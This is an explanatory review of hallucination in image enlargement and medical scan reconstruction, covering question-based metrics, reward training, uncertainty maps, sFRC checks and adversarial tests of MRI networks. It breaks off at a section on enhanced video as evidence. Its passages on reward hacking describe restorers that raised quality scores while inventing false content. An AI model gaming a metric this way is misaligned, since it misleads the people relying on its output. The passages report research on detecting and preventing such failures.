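An open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, lists visible features of the original, including both meaning (such as the type of scene, objects and readable text) and appearance (such as colours, edges and textures). For each feature, it writes a question and an answer of one to three words. It then does the same for the enlargement without seeing the original. Questions from the original can be used to find what the enlargement lost or altered, and questions from the enlargement can be used to find what it added.

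The model does not answer the questions afresh. Instead, the method measures how probable the model finds each stored answer when it looks at each image. For an image I, a question q and an answer a, let ℓ(I; q, a) be the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. The answer score subtracts the same quantity computed without any image:

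s(I; q, a) = ℓ(I; q, a) − ℓ(no image; q, a).

With G for the original and E for the enlargement, the forward score is

F = average over questions from G of { s(G) − s(E) if s(G) > −2, otherwise 0 },

and the reverse score is

R = average over questions from E of { max(0, s(E) − s(G) − 0.5) if s(E) > 0, otherwise 0 }.

The final score is H = F + R, and lower is better. The conditions on s(G) and s(E) discard questions whose answers have little support even in the image they came from. The margin of 0.5 keeps small differences out of the reverse score.

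Suppose a shop sign reads "bakery" in the original and "banker" in the enlargement, and that each answer has a log-probability of −6 without an image (all numbers here are invented). "Bakery" has a log-probability of −0.2 given the original and −4.2 given the enlargement, so its answer scores are 5.8 and 1.8, and it adds the difference of 4 to the forward sum. "Banker" has a log-probability of −0.3 given the enlargement and −5.3 given the original, so it adds the difference of 5, minus the margin of 0.5, to the reverse sum. The no-image term cancels when one answer score is subtracted from another, so it affects only which questions count.

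The forward score falls if an answer from the original becomes more probable in the enlargement, perhaps because the lettering is crisper, and this improvement can hide a real loss elsewhere. The reverse score, by contrast, never goes below zero.

Asking the questions makes VHA slow, at about 101 seconds per pair of images on one graphics card, and the method as a whole can't pass training gradients back to a restorer. Ryou and colleagues therefore trained a small network, VHA+, to predict the VHA score directly from the two images, which takes 17 milliseconds. VHA+ starts from DINOv3, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing what it shows, and measures the distance between the two images' lists. Training adjusts the last four layers so that this distance matches the VHA score.

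### How well the scores match human ratings

Ryou and colleagues built a test called VHA-bench to compare the scores. They shrank 90 photographs from 512 by 512 pixels to 128 by 128 and had six generative models enlarge them again, which gave 540 pairs of original and enlargement. Each of 200 participants rated 54 pairs from 1 (no hallucination) to 5 (severe), with instructions to ignore differences only in sharpness or noise. Each pair received about 20 ratings.

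| Score | Basis | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| VHA+ | Trained to predict VHA | 0.659 |
| VHA | Questions about both images | 0.618 |
| Hallucination Score's prompt | Grade from 1 to 5 with detailed criteria | 0.543 |
| Direct rating | Grade from 1 to 5 with a short definition | 0.497 |
| CLIP | Distance between image features | 0.282 |
| PSNR | Squared error | 0.162 |
| LPIPS | Distance between network activations | 0.083 |
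| DINO | Distance between image features | 0.081 |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and pattern | 0.010 |
| MUSIQ | Predicted quality, no original | −0.008 |

Asking questions about both images helped considerably. The forward score alone reached 0.516, and the reverse score alone reached 0.465. Questions about meaning mattered more than questions about appearance (0.539 versus 0.204).

Ryou and colleagues tested only the prompt from Hallucination Score, running it on Qwen3-VL-8B, the model behind VHA, instead of on GPT-4o. This makes the comparison of the two procedures fair, but GPT-4o or a newer model might do better with the same prompt. The figure for VHA+ may also be slightly too high, because the chosen training settings are the ones that gave the highest rank correlation on VHA-bench itself. Other settings gave correlations between 0.596 and 0.659, still far above the older scores.

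VHA+ matched human judgments slightly better than the VHA scores it was trained on, perhaps because training on tens of thousands of images averaged out some of the noise in those scores. Its rank correlation of 0.66 still leaves many pictures in the wrong order, so VHA+ is more useful for comparing models over many images than for deciding whether to trust one photograph.

### Conflicting results on DINO features

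Unmodified DINO features did barely better than chance on VHA-bench, which is surprising. Ren and colleagues had concluded that features from DINO and from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, were the best stand-ins for their score among measures that can pass gradients back to a restorer. They then used both for training.

The studies measured different things. Ren and colleagues chose DINO based on correlations with GPT-4o's grades, but even the best features correlated no more than 0.35 with those grades, and the grades correlate only 0.54 with human ratings. They also used an older version, DINOv2, which did better with features that describe each part of the picture separately (0.33) than with a single summary of the whole picture (0.26). VHA-bench used a whole-picture summary from DINOv3.

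The studies also used different images and models. Ren and colleagues used inputs with simulated blur, noise and compression, and one of their four models was Swin2SR, which produces blurry images. VHA-bench only shrank its inputs, and all six of its models were generative. CLIP's summary did about as well in both studies (0.31 in the first and 0.28 in the second), so the difference in method can't fully explain DINO's poor result.

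DINOv3 seems to capture the relevant information, because retraining its last four layers raised the correlation from 0.081 to 0.659. Before retraining, its distance probably gave too much weight to differences that people didn't regard as hallucinations.

A weak correlation also doesn't rule out DINO as a training signal. Training only has to pull an output towards its original, which is easier than ranking finished pictures correctly, and the feature distance is zero when the output and original are identical. Only a separate test can show whether such training reduces the errors people notice.

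### Keeping the enlargement consistent with the input

Training on pixel error pushes a restorer towards blur, while adversarial training, which rewards realism, pushes it towards sharp guesses. Many restorers combine the two, and the pixel-error term narrows the range of guesses. *Explorable Super Resolution* compared two versions of a network whose output could be varied with a control signal. When the network was trained with the usual losses, which compare the output with the original, changing the signal changed pixel values by 3.6 on average. Without those losses, it changed them by 7.2, while realism was about the same and the typical pixel error rose only from 17.5 to 18.2.

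That network could do without a pixel loss because a fixed calculation forced every output to match the input when shrunk. If u is the network's raw output and K is the forward model, the corrected output is

x̂ = u + K†(y − Ku).

The calculation shrinks the raw output, compares the result with the input y, and spreads the difference back over the large image. *GAN Prior based Null-Space Learning for Consistent Super-Resolution* (2022) uses the same formula.

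In the two-pixel example, suppose the reading is 5 and the network returns (3, 8), which averages 5.5. The correction subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and gives (2.5, 7.5). The squared error falls from 1 to 0.5 if the original was (2, 8), and from 61 to 60.5 if it was (8, 2). The correction cannot increase the error if the forward model is right and there is no noise, but it does not reverse an edge when the network gets its direction wrong.

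In practice the gain is small. Adding the correction to EDSR, an established network trained on pixel error, raised its PSNR for fourfold enlargement from 30.30 to 30.37. The correction is more useful when a photograph is blurred differently from the training images, because a developer can put the right blur into K without retraining the network.

The training loss can also penalise enlargements that don't match the original photograph when shrunk. *OracleZoom* (Roy Dipta, Sarwar and Parvez, 2026) trains a model that zooms in repeatedly, enlarging its own output fourfold each time. Four steps magnify the image 256 times, and a complete original at that scale would take up about 52 gigabytes. The researchers have originals for the first step only. During training, they let the model take a second step, shrink the result back to the scale of the first and compare it with the matching part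 of the real photograph. This is a stronger check than comparing it with the previous output, which may already contain false details.

The researchers measured hallucination by showing two AI graders, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol, the real view alongside the enlargements. At sixteenfold magnification, the graders flagged false content in 59% of judgements without the extra loss and 45% with it. At that magnification, the full method produced sharper pictures than Chain-of-Zoom, the program the researchers started from, but Chain-of-Zoom's hallucination rate was also 45%. The graders were told to accept fine detail wherever the real view was too blurry to show it, so the rates exclude invented detail that nobody could check.

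In *Detail Continuation over a Trustworthy Coarse Scale for Autoregressive Super-Resolution*, Fang, Wu and colleagues (2026) modify a model that generates an image from coarse to fine, where an early mistake can spread into every later stage. A small image already shows the coarse structure fairly reliably, so they predict the coarse stages directly from the input and leave only the finer ones to the generator.

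Fang and colleagues report fewer hallucinations on 100 test images, although PSNR fell slightly on all three standard test sets. The method protects large structures such as walls and windows, but the lettering and texture that appear in the fine stages are still guesses.

### Rewarding features that match the original

Checking an output against its input cannot show whether the details that the input lost were restored correctly. The original is available during training, however, so Ren and colleagues used it to reward the right content. They added a small set of trainable weights to both SeeSR and PASD. The reward was the similarity between the DINO or CLIP features of the output and those of the original, plus a term based on MUSIQ. They trained the new weights for only 200 updates, passing gradients from the reward back through the diffusion steps.

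GPT-4o scored the enlarged images for hallucinations, with 5 meaning none. On 3,000 test images, the DINO version raised SeeSR's average score from 2.99 to 3.85 and PASD's from 2.54 to 3.74. The gains were smaller on real camera photographs, where SeeSR's average rose from 2.92 to 3.69 and PASD's from 2.89 to 3.52.

LPIPS and MUSIQ improved along with the hallucination score on the 3,000 images, but SeeSR's PSNR fell from 23.7 to 23.0 and PASD's from 23.6 to 22.5. Anyone selecting models by PSNR would have rejected both retrained models. GPT-4o was not part of the reward, so its grades are more convincing than the reward would be. But Ren and colleagues did not have people rate the retrained models, so the size of the improvement depends on how well GPT-4o's grades match human judgement.

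### Why training needs a quality term

Ordinary bicubic enlargement, which computes each new pixel from its neighbours by a fixed formula, scored 4.67 with GPT-4o on the same 3,000 images, better than any of the trained models. But its MUSIQ score was 19.9, against 68.7 for SeeSR. Bicubic enlargement does well with GPT-4o because it adds almost no detail that could be false, and GPT-4o was instructed not to penalise blur. A restoration model trained only to avoid hallucination can therefore score well by blurring its output.

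When Ren and colleagues rewarded SeeSR only for matching DINO's final-layer features, its hallucination score rose to 4.25, but its MUSIQ image-quality score fell to 31.7. Using features from intermediate layers preserved more sharpness, and adding a MUSIQ term to the reward restored the rest.

A quality term carries the opposite risk. When the researchers replaced the DINO reward with squared error and gave the MUSIQ quality score enough weight, MUSIQ rose to 75.0, but the pictures filled with false content and the hallucination score dropped to 1.61 (lower is worse). This is an example of reward hacking, in which training raises a score without producing what the score is meant to measure.

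*FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with CLIP-IQA. Training the restorer DiT4SR on that metric raised its CLIP-IQA score from 0.550 to 0.596 on real photographs, but LPIPS and MUSIQ got worse and artefacts appeared in parts of the pictures. The researchers built a reward model that also maps the defects. To train it, they pasted regions from flawed enlargements into clean photographs, so they knew where each flaw was.

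Retraining with this reward improved all three scores, and people preferred the retrained model to the original DiT4SR for fidelity in 77% of comparisons. But the reward model is given only the enlargement, so although it can penalise a smeared window, it can't detect that a clear 8 should have been a 3.

Roy Dipta and colleagues removed the parts of their training loss one at a time. Each row below gives the result at sixteenfold magnification:

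| Training | CLIP-IQA (higher is better) | Judgements that flagged false content |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.710 | 45% |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.727 | 59% |
| Without the quality term | 0.594 | 34% |
| Without the limit on drifting from the starting model | 0.794 | 100% |
| Trained only on the first step, against originals | 0.453 | 27% |

The version with the highest quality score was judged to contain false content every time. It covered surfaces with a repeating pattern like fish scales, and the quality network gave this pattern high scores. The full method avoids this by keeping each output close to what the starting model would have produced. At this magnification, every version that scored higher on quality than the full method also hallucinated more.

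### Training on VHA+

Ryou and colleagues applied the same idea to VOSR, a 2026 model that enlarges an image in one step. They kept its original training loss and added two terms:

L = L_original + 0.1 × VHA+ − 0.001 × MUSIQ.

After 1,000 updates the retrained model was better than VOSR on every score they reported, on two sets of real photographs. In one example, a digit 8 that VOSR had distorted became readable again. On the RealSR photographs, the results with and without each term were:

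| Model | MUSIQ (higher is better) | VHA (lower is better) | VHA+ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic enlargement | 25.8 | 0.986 | 0.806 |
| VOSR | 70.0 | 1.019 | 0.928 |
| VOSR with MUSIQ only | 75.9 | 1.372 | 1.172 |
| VOSR with VHA+ only | 51.3 | 0.874 | 0.565 |
| VOSR with both | 71.0 | 0.949 | 0.641 |

On RealSR, the combined version improved by 31% on VHA+ but only 7% on VHA. On DRealSR, it improved by 34% and 5%. The two scores have different spreads, so percentages alone could mislead. On RealSR, the six untrained generative models range from 0.93 to 1.18 on VHA+ and from 1.02 to 1.44 on VHA. The combined version's gain on VHA+ is larger than the gap between the best and worst of those models, while its gain on VHA is about a sixth of the gap.

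This is probably because training optimised VHA+ directly. VHA+ approximates VHA and was learned from the outputs of a single restorer, PiSA-SR. Training can bring the two images closer in the network's features without changing the answers to VHA's questions. The results on RealSR support this explanation. When the researchers raised the weight on VHA+ from 0.05 to 0.2, VHA+ fell from 0.686 to 0.621, but VHA rose slightly, from 0.916 to 0.936. On DRealSR both scores fell, so the extra weight did help in some cases.

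VHA gives the more cautious estimate of the real improvement, but it is not fully independent because VHA+ learned from it. Asking people to rate VOSR's output before and after retraining would settle how much it improved, but the participants in VHA-bench rated only existing models. For now, the evidence supports a modest reduction in false content at about the same sharpness.

### Showing users what is uncertain

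Better training does not remove all invented detail, so some researchers try to show users where it is. The software in *Explorable Super Resolution* lets a user test alternatives. In one example, a car's number plate had a 1 in the middle, but a standard enlargement made it look like a 0. The user could try each digit in turn while the software kept the result consistent with the small image. The digits 0, 1 and 8 all fitted with only minor artefacts, so the user could not tell from the photograph which was right.

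Trying alternatives by hand works for one digit, but a whole photograph needs a map of how uncertain each pixel is. This map is usually made by enlarging the image several times with different random noise and measuring how much each pixel varies. *Patch-PODiff-ViT* (2026) calculates a similar map without repeated runs. On faces, the uncertainty was highest around the eyes, mouth and hair, which people also use to recognise someone.

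*QUSR* (2026) instead uses an uncertainty map to set how much noise to add to each area. It adds more in uncertain areas, such as edges and textures, to give the model more freedom to generate detail, and little in flat areas, to preserve input that was already reliable. But this encourages the model to invent detail where the input gives the least guidance.

A map of variation has no built-in threshold for what to trust. Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025), in *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, set one using conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns errors on known examples into a guarantee about new ones:

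1. Collect n high-resolution photographs that the restorer did not train on, shrink them and enlarge them again.
2. Choose a limit t and trust only the pixels whose variation is at most t.
3. In each photograph, find the largest error among the trusted pixels.
4. Add up these errors, add 3 and divide by n + 1. Use the highest t for which the result is no more than a chosen level α.

The errors run from 0 to 3, so the added 3 allows for the worst possible error in the next photograph. With α = 0.1, the method needs at least 29 photographs before it can mark anything as trustworthy. It works with any restorer, even one available only through a company's website.

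The method guarantees that the largest error in the trusted area will average no more than α over many photographs, but an individual photograph can still have a serious error there. The guarantee assumes that new photographs resemble the calibration set. If some calibration photographs were also in the training data, the limit rises by a known amount. For example, if 20 of 100 calibration photographs were in the training data, a limit of 0.1 rises to about 0.125.

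The meaning of the guarantee depends on how one measures error. In one version, people marked every visible difference between the enlargement and the original. With α set to 0.187, at most about 19% of photographs should then have a visible difference inside the trusted area. To meet this limit, the method marked large parts of the example pictures as untrustworthy, and those parts did differ from the originals in colour, texture or lighting.

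A looser measure blurs both images before comparing them. This enlarges the trusted area only by weakening the guarantee, because heavy blurring can hide a wrong digit. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) describes a related problem with methods that return a set of possible images. A badly designed set can satisfy its guarantee by including almost every image, which tells the user very little.

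Variation also can't reveal an error that the restorer makes every time. A program that always outputs (2, 8) shows no variation, even when the original was (8, 2). Calibration makes up for this only on average, by lowering the limit when such errors are common. A detector trained on labelled hallucinations could find such errors directly. *HalluGen* (2025) creates training examples by inserting realistic false details at known places, and detectors trained on these examples also found errors in real restorations without the original. The examples so far are all MRI scans, and nobody has yet shown that the approach works on photographs.

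## Medical scans: false and missing anatomy

A scanner can finish sooner or expose the patient to less radiation if it collects less data and software fills in the rest. If the software fills it in incorrectly, a radiologist may see a lesion that the patient does not have, or miss one that is there.

### Why scanners measure less

An MRI scanner measures how much of each of many wave-like patterns the image contains, from broad ones that give the overall shapes to narrow ones that give fine detail. Software then adds the patterns together to form the image. Scans take a long time because the scanner has to collect all these measurements. With an acceleration factor of 3, it collects only a third of them. If the software treats the missing measurements as zero, the image can show overlapping copies of the anatomy, called aliasing. A network trained on complete scans can remove much of the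 aliasing and noise.

Many hospitals already speed up MRI by two to four times with older mathematical methods. Çukur, Dar and colleagues (2025), in *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction*, estimate how much more time newer methods could save:

| Examination | Usual length in minutes | Possible length in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20–30 | 5–10 |
| Abdomen | 30–45 | 10–15 |
| Heart | 30–60 | 10–20 |
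| Whole body | 45–90 | 15–30 |

Shorter scans also produce better images, because patients have less time to move. Movement blurs the picture and sometimes means a second scan is needed. Children and critically ill people find it especially hard to lie still. Haller (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, also cites shorter waiting lists and lower costs. At the clinics where UCLA Health (2025) introduced AI-accelerated scanning, waiting times fell by about three quarters. This is the hospital's own before-and-after figure, so other changes may have contributed.

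The main concern in CT is radiation, because the scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles. Using a weaker beam or fewer angles reduces the dose. Granstedt and colleagues write that lower doses and shorter scans have driven two decades of progress in medical imaging. They also warn that even a large training collection may lack a particular patient's rare abnormality.

### Additive and subtractive errors

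*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (Kc, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counts two kinds of error as hallucinations. An additive error puts a false structure into the scan, and a subtractive error removes a real one. The false second loop of bowel in the enlarged CT scan and a plaque-like spot in the same image are both additive errors.

*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) reproduces an example of a subtractive error from earlier research. The original knee scan shows a tear in the meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the joint, but the network's version does not show the tear.

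In the 2020 fastMRI challenge, a public competition, teams reconstructed brain images from incomplete MRI data, and the organisers compared the results with complete scans. Some entries contained false structures, including an extra sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface). According to Iagaru and colleagues, even some of the highest-ranked entries had such errors.

Older reconstruction methods make mistakes too, but radiologists have learned to recognise many of them, such as the streaks from metal implants. Granstedt and colleagues therefore define a hallucination as a *plausible* error. They point out that an AI system could make fewer serious errors than an older method and still harm more patients. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the older method makes ten serious errors in a thousand scans and radiologists recognise nine, while the AI makes four and they recognise one. Radiologists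 would then miss one error from the older method and three from the AI.

They also separate "impactful" hallucinations from "benign" ones, which make no difference to the task. The label can change over time. A false spot on the edge of a scan may be harmless when a doctor is looking for something else, but it may mislead another doctor who reads the same scan a year later.

### Deep Resolve in use

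Deep Resolve is a family of MRI reconstruction tools from Siemens Healthineers. According to Behl, writing for the company, its Boost component deals with the noise from highly accelerated scanning, and its Sharp component increases sharpness and resolution.

*Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality across routine neuroradiologic examinations* (Lyo and colleagues) compared Deep Resolve with conventional scanning in 26 patients. Four neuroradiologists rated 113 pairs of sequences without knowing which were accelerated. (A sequence is a series of images taken with particular scanner settings, and most examinations include several.) On a five-point scale, the average scores for noise, clarity of structures and overall quality were all between 3.5 and 3.6, slightly above neutral.

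However, the raters hardly agreed with one another, with agreement ranging from 0.06 to 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Lyo and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of scan are functionally equivalent, but the poor agreement could mean that the ratings were too unreliable to reveal a real difference.

Hakim and colleagues looked for new errors in brain scans made with Deep Resolve Boost, and Iagaru and colleagues quote their results from the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of sequences looked at least as good as the standard ones. Yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, and in 27.3% artefacts were more pronounced. The new artefacts often appeared in the brainstem and in the grey matter deep in the brain. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clearly outlined than on standard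 scans.

These results are compatible because a small local fault has little effect on an overall quality rating. In two patients, the accelerated images had slightly less noise and looked slightly better than the standard ones, but they showed new spots in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. The radiologists checked other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed three-dimensional images, and found no lesions there.

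The alarming figure of 84.8% counts artefacts of every kind, many of which look nothing like disease, so it isn't a rate of false lesions, let alone of wrong diagnoses. It does show that good ratings for overall quality are no evidence that a reconstruction is free of local errors.

### Comparing scans patch by patch

Kc and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), built a method for finding such local errors. They call it scanning Fourier ring correlation, or sFRC. It compares a restored scan with a reference made from complete measurements:

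1. Cut both images into matching patches, for example 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Split each patch into wave-like patterns and group these into "rings", from broad patterns to narrow ones.
3. For each ring, measure how well the patterns in the two patches match.
4. Find the ring where the match drops below a chosen level, and flag the patch if this happens too early, at patterns that are still fairly broad.

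The match for a ring q is

FRC(q) = Σ F₁ F₂* / √(Σ |F₁|² × Σ |F₂|²),

where F₁ and F₂ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches (the strength and position of each pattern), the star marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers all the patterns in the ring. A value of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

Comparing patches keeps a small error from being averaged away across a large, accurate image. Splitting the patches into rings helps because the broadest patterns nearly always match, even when a patch contains a false structure, while the narrowest are mostly noise and hardly ever match. The hallucinations that Kc and colleagues studied appeared mainly in patterns of intermediate width.

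To decide what counts as too early, experts mark known errors in a few images. If the match for these errors drops at x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_k, the threshold is

x_h = max(x₁, ..., x_k) + ε,

where ε is a tiny margin. Suppose three known errors drop at 20%, 26% and 31% of the finest detail that the pixels can hold (invented figures). The threshold is then just above 31%. A new patch that drops at 28% gets a flag, and one that drops at 45% does not.

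For their main test, Kc and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network to enlarge CT images fourfold, using scans from six patients. After consulting a medical officer, they marked false plaques, indentations and distortions in five images. The rule gave a threshold of 0.35 cycles per millimetre, but they lowered it to 0.33, or about 32% of the finest detail, and set the matching level at 0.5.

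They then applied sFRC to 188 images from another patient, divided into 12,032 patches. CT software can apply a smoother or sharper filter, called a kernel, to the same raw data. The network had learned only from smooth-kernel images. sFRC flagged 451 patches (3.7%) on smooth-kernel images and 787 (6.5%) on sharp-kernel ones. The increase fits the pattern that networks generally do worse on images unlike their training data.

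The flagged patches also contained kinds of errors that nobody had marked, including merged structures and missing details. In one place, the network showed fat as air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none, so this error could easily affect a diagnosis.

A more advanced network scored better on PSNR and SSIM but had more flagged patches, with 502 on smooth images and 901 on sharp ones. Kc and colleagues suggest it may have hallucinated more or set off more false alarms, and they found a false alarm in one of its images. Readers have not checked every patch, so the share of wrong flags is unknown.

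Ordinary bicubic enlargement had by far the most flagged patches, at 37% on smooth images and 39% on sharp ones. sFRC flags lost detail as well as invented detail, unlike GPT-4o's hallucination score for photographs, which ignores blur. This makes sense for medicine, where blur can hide a lesion, but the number of flags therefore doesn't show how much detail a network has invented.

The percentages also describe only one patient, and the five images used to set the threshold came from the same patient. The percentages are useful for comparing networks but not for estimating how often errors occur in a hospital.

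### What sFRC misses

In one abdominal image, sFRC missed several hallucinated areas that it flagged in nearby slices of the same scan. It can miss an error that is spread across several patches or surrounded by uniform tissue, because the mismatch in each patch may be too small. Kc and colleagues therefore recommend running sFRC on a stack of neighbouring images. sFRC tended to miss small errors with patches of 96 by 96 pixels or more, and it raised more false alarms with patches of 32 by 32 or less.

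The threshold can determine whether sFRC finds anything. In another test, a more advanced method reconstructed a CT image from only 36 X-ray views. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels and the threshold of 0.33, sFRC flagged nothing. With smaller patches and a threshold of 0.50, it flagged several areas. The researchers compared these with the complete scan in consultation with a medical officer and confirmed errors such as altered bowel and false dark bands. So a result of zero may only mean that the settings were lenient. Kc and colleagues propose plotting the share of flagged patches across a range of thresholds, though checking this curve against expert judgement would take a lot of work.

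sFRC's biggest limitation is its need for a reference scan. Developers can use it to test a reconstruction method before release, but a hospital can't use it on a patient who has had only the fast scan.

### Null-space maps

Bhadra and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to separate errors by their cause. If x is the original, x̂ is the restored image and K is the forward model, the error splits as

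x̂ − x = K†K(x̂ − x) + (I − K†K)(x̂ − x),

where I leaves an image unchanged. The first term is the error in the measured part, which can come from noise or faulty processing. The second lies in the null space, where the network had only its training to go on. In the two-pixel example, a restorer that returns (8, 2) when the original was (2, 8) makes an error of (6, −6). All of it lies in the null space, because both pairs average 5.

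sFRC can't make this distinction, but it is easier to use. Null-space maps require an exact mathematical description of the scanner, which developers may not have, and the calculation can exceed a computer's memory. Someone must also choose how large an error has to be before the map marks it, and no general rule exists for this. Like sFRC, the maps need the true image.

Kc and colleagues compared the two methods on MRI scans from a study of children with epilepsy. A network trained on adult brains had reconstructed the scans from a third of the data. The researchers tuned sFRC on one image to agree with the null-space and error maps, then tested it on four others. The areas marked by the two methods mostly overlapped. The researchers also reviewed the patches that sFRC flagged with the help of a medical officer, and found a real fault in nearly all of them.

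Both methods also missed errors. The maps missed a place where the network had removed a sulcus. On images from an older reconstruction method, sFRC missed damage to the fornices, bundles of nerve fibres deep in the brain. Neither method marked one area where the grey matter had become too thick. Using both would catch more errors than using either alone, but not all of them.

### Does the diagnosis change?

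Neither method measures whether an error would mislead a doctor. Reader studies come closer to measuring this. In these studies, radiologists look for lesions on different versions of a scan, and researchers compare their answers.

Several such studies favour learned reconstruction. AuntMinnie's *Deep-learning accelerated brain MRI improves stroke lesion detection* reports on a study led by Sebastian Altmann of the University Medical Center Mainz, in which accelerated scans revealed fresh stroke damage better than conventional ones. In *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025), three readers examined scans of 47 patients for tumours that had spread to the brain. Super-resolution improved detection compared with another learned reconstruction, so the study can't show whether learned reconstruction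 is safer than conventional reconstruction.

Studies of this size can show that a method helps with common lesions, but they can easily miss a rare hallucination. If a method created a false lesion in one patient in a hundred, a study of 47 patients would have a 62% chance of including no such case. Reader studies also test one task at a time, as Kc and colleagues point out, while hallucinations vary and are hard to predict. A study of tumour detection might not reveal that a network had thickened the grey matter.

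### Provoking false structures on purpose

Another way to test a network is to look for small changes to its input that cause large errors. Buğday and colleagues did this with two networks, U-Net and E2E-VarNet, on knee and brain scans from the fastMRI collection. They drew a short white line in the middle of each reconstructed image, then searched for a tiny change to the scanner data that would make the same line appear in the network's output.

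If z is the scanner data, δ the change, F the network, t the image with the line, and m a mask that is 1 around the line and 0 elsewhere, the search minimised

‖m ⊙ (F(z + δ) − t)‖² / |m| + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (F(z + δ) − F(z))‖² / |1 − m|.

⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel, and |m| and |1 − m| are the numbers of pixels inside and outside the marked area. The first term rewards drawing the line, and the second rewards keeping the rest of the image unchanged. No value in δ could exceed one millionth.

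The altered data looked the same as the originals when turned into images without a network. The average PSNR between the two was at least 50 decibels, a very close match. When networks reconstructed the images, it fell to between 26 and 42 decibels, depending on the network and the type of scan. The damage often spread well beyond the line. Some brain images gained what looked like extra sulci, and some knee joints changed shape.

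Buğday and colleagues could detect these changes with PSNR only because they had a clean reconstruction to compare with. A hospital would not have one, so the researchers also tried a check that a hospital could run. They reconstructed the same data with total variation, an older method that favours smooth areas with clear edges, and compared the network's image with the result using PSNR, SSIM and normalised error. On all three measures, the scores for clean and altered data overlapped almost completely, so no cut-off could reliably separate them.

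Buğday and colleagues conclude that ordinary scanner noise could cause such hallucinations too. Their experiments don't establish this, because they searched for the most damaging change and did not test random noise of the same size. They also judged which structures in the example images were false without using independent radiologists. They acknowledge that the inserted details may not always be very visible.

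Earlier studies disagree about whether the problem is unique to neural networks. Buğday and colleagues cite Darestani and colleagues, who found that specially designed changes could cause errors in older methods too, and Genzel and colleagues, who found neural networks resilient. Buğday and colleagues suggest training networks on altered inputs so that such changes affect the networks less. This might protect against deliberate manipulation, but the networks can still add false details or erase real ones.

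### Testing before and after approval

Çukur and colleagues describe how a reconstruction method usually reaches hospitals. Developers test it on phantoms (objects of known shape that stand in for a patient), then on stored patient data and in clinical trials. They apply for FDA clearance in the United States or a CE mark in Europe, and are expected to monitor the product's performance after launch. Deep Resolve has FDA clearance. According to Kc and colleagues, the number of FDA authorisations for AI software that reconstructs or processes images has grown by about 25% a year since 2018.

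Phantom tests are poorly suited to finding hallucinations. A typical phantom contains discs, wires or bars in a uniform background, which engineers use to measure sharpness and noise. These measures were designed for older methods that apply the same fixed rule to every image. A network can reproduce the bars perfectly and still add a false fold to a bowel, because what it adds depends on the anatomy in the scan.

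Both groups of FDA researchers suggest additional tests. Kc and colleagues offer sFRC as a bench test that developers can run before studying how well a method works across different patients and scanners. Granstedt and colleagues recommend using benchmark scans with diagnoses confirmed by follow-up and evaluating methods on several medical tasks, because a change that helps with one task may hurt another. These are scientific proposals, not rules for manufacturers, and the sFRC paper says it does not represent FDA policy.

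### Ways to reduce the risk

Collecting more data is the most direct remedy. Kc and colleagues ran sFRC on the four children's brain scans at several levels of acceleration. "Plain" reconstruction here means the standard mathematical conversion without a network:

| Data collected | Reconstruction | Patches flagged, out of 196 |
|---|---|---|
| All | Plain | 2 |
| Half | Plain | 22 |
| A third | Plain | 60 |
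| A third | Neural network | 43 |
| A third | Total variation | 42 |

The network improved on the plain reconstruction from the same data, but its output still had nearly twice as many flagged patches as a plain reconstruction from half the data. Total variation did about as well as the network, so false detail is not unique to AI. The test used only four images and a network trained on adults, so the exact numbers matter less than the overall pattern. A hospital could use high acceleration for patients who can't lie still and a slower scan when a small detail will decide the treatment.

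For some tasks, the input determines so little of the output that it is better not to use AI. Granstedt and colleagues give the example of producing a CT image from a PET scan, which shows activity in the body rather than its structure. They write that hallucinations are to be expected in this task and advise against using generative models for it.

Checking a suspicious finding against another MRI sequence worked for the two patients with false spots in their temporal lobes. Researchers also test new methods this way. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2∗-Weighted Images*, Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) looked for tiny bleeds in the brains of 69 patients and used a different sequence as the reference standard.

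Comparing sequences is most convincing as a check when the software reconstructs each one separately. Some newer methods reconstruct several sequences together or use one to guide another, which improves quality at high acceleration. But Çukur and colleagues warn that features can leak from one sequence into another if the images are poorly aligned. A false spot might then appear in both images, so the second would seem to confirm the first. Comparison is also better at detecting false features than missing ones, because a radiologist who sees nothing unusual has no particular reason to compare the sequences.

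Hospitals can also keep the unprocessed scan. Granstedt and colleagues note that a radiologist who suspects that conventional smoothing has blurred a lesion can turn it off and look again. Keeping the raw measurements from an accelerated scan would allow a similar check, because software could reconstruct an image from them without the network. That image would be noisy and have faults of its own, as the 60 flagged patches show, so it could not settle whether a doubtful spot was real. But if the spot appeared only in the network's version, the radiologist would have good reason to repeat that part of the scan at full length.

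## Enhanced images and video as evidence

Nobody can film a shooting again the way a hospital can repeat a doubtful scan, so police and courts have to use whatever a phone or security camera recorded, even if it is too small or blurred to show a face, a hand or a number plate clearly. Generative software can make such a recording look sharp by adding likely detail, and a juror may mistake that detail for something the camera recorded.

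### State of Washington v. Puloka

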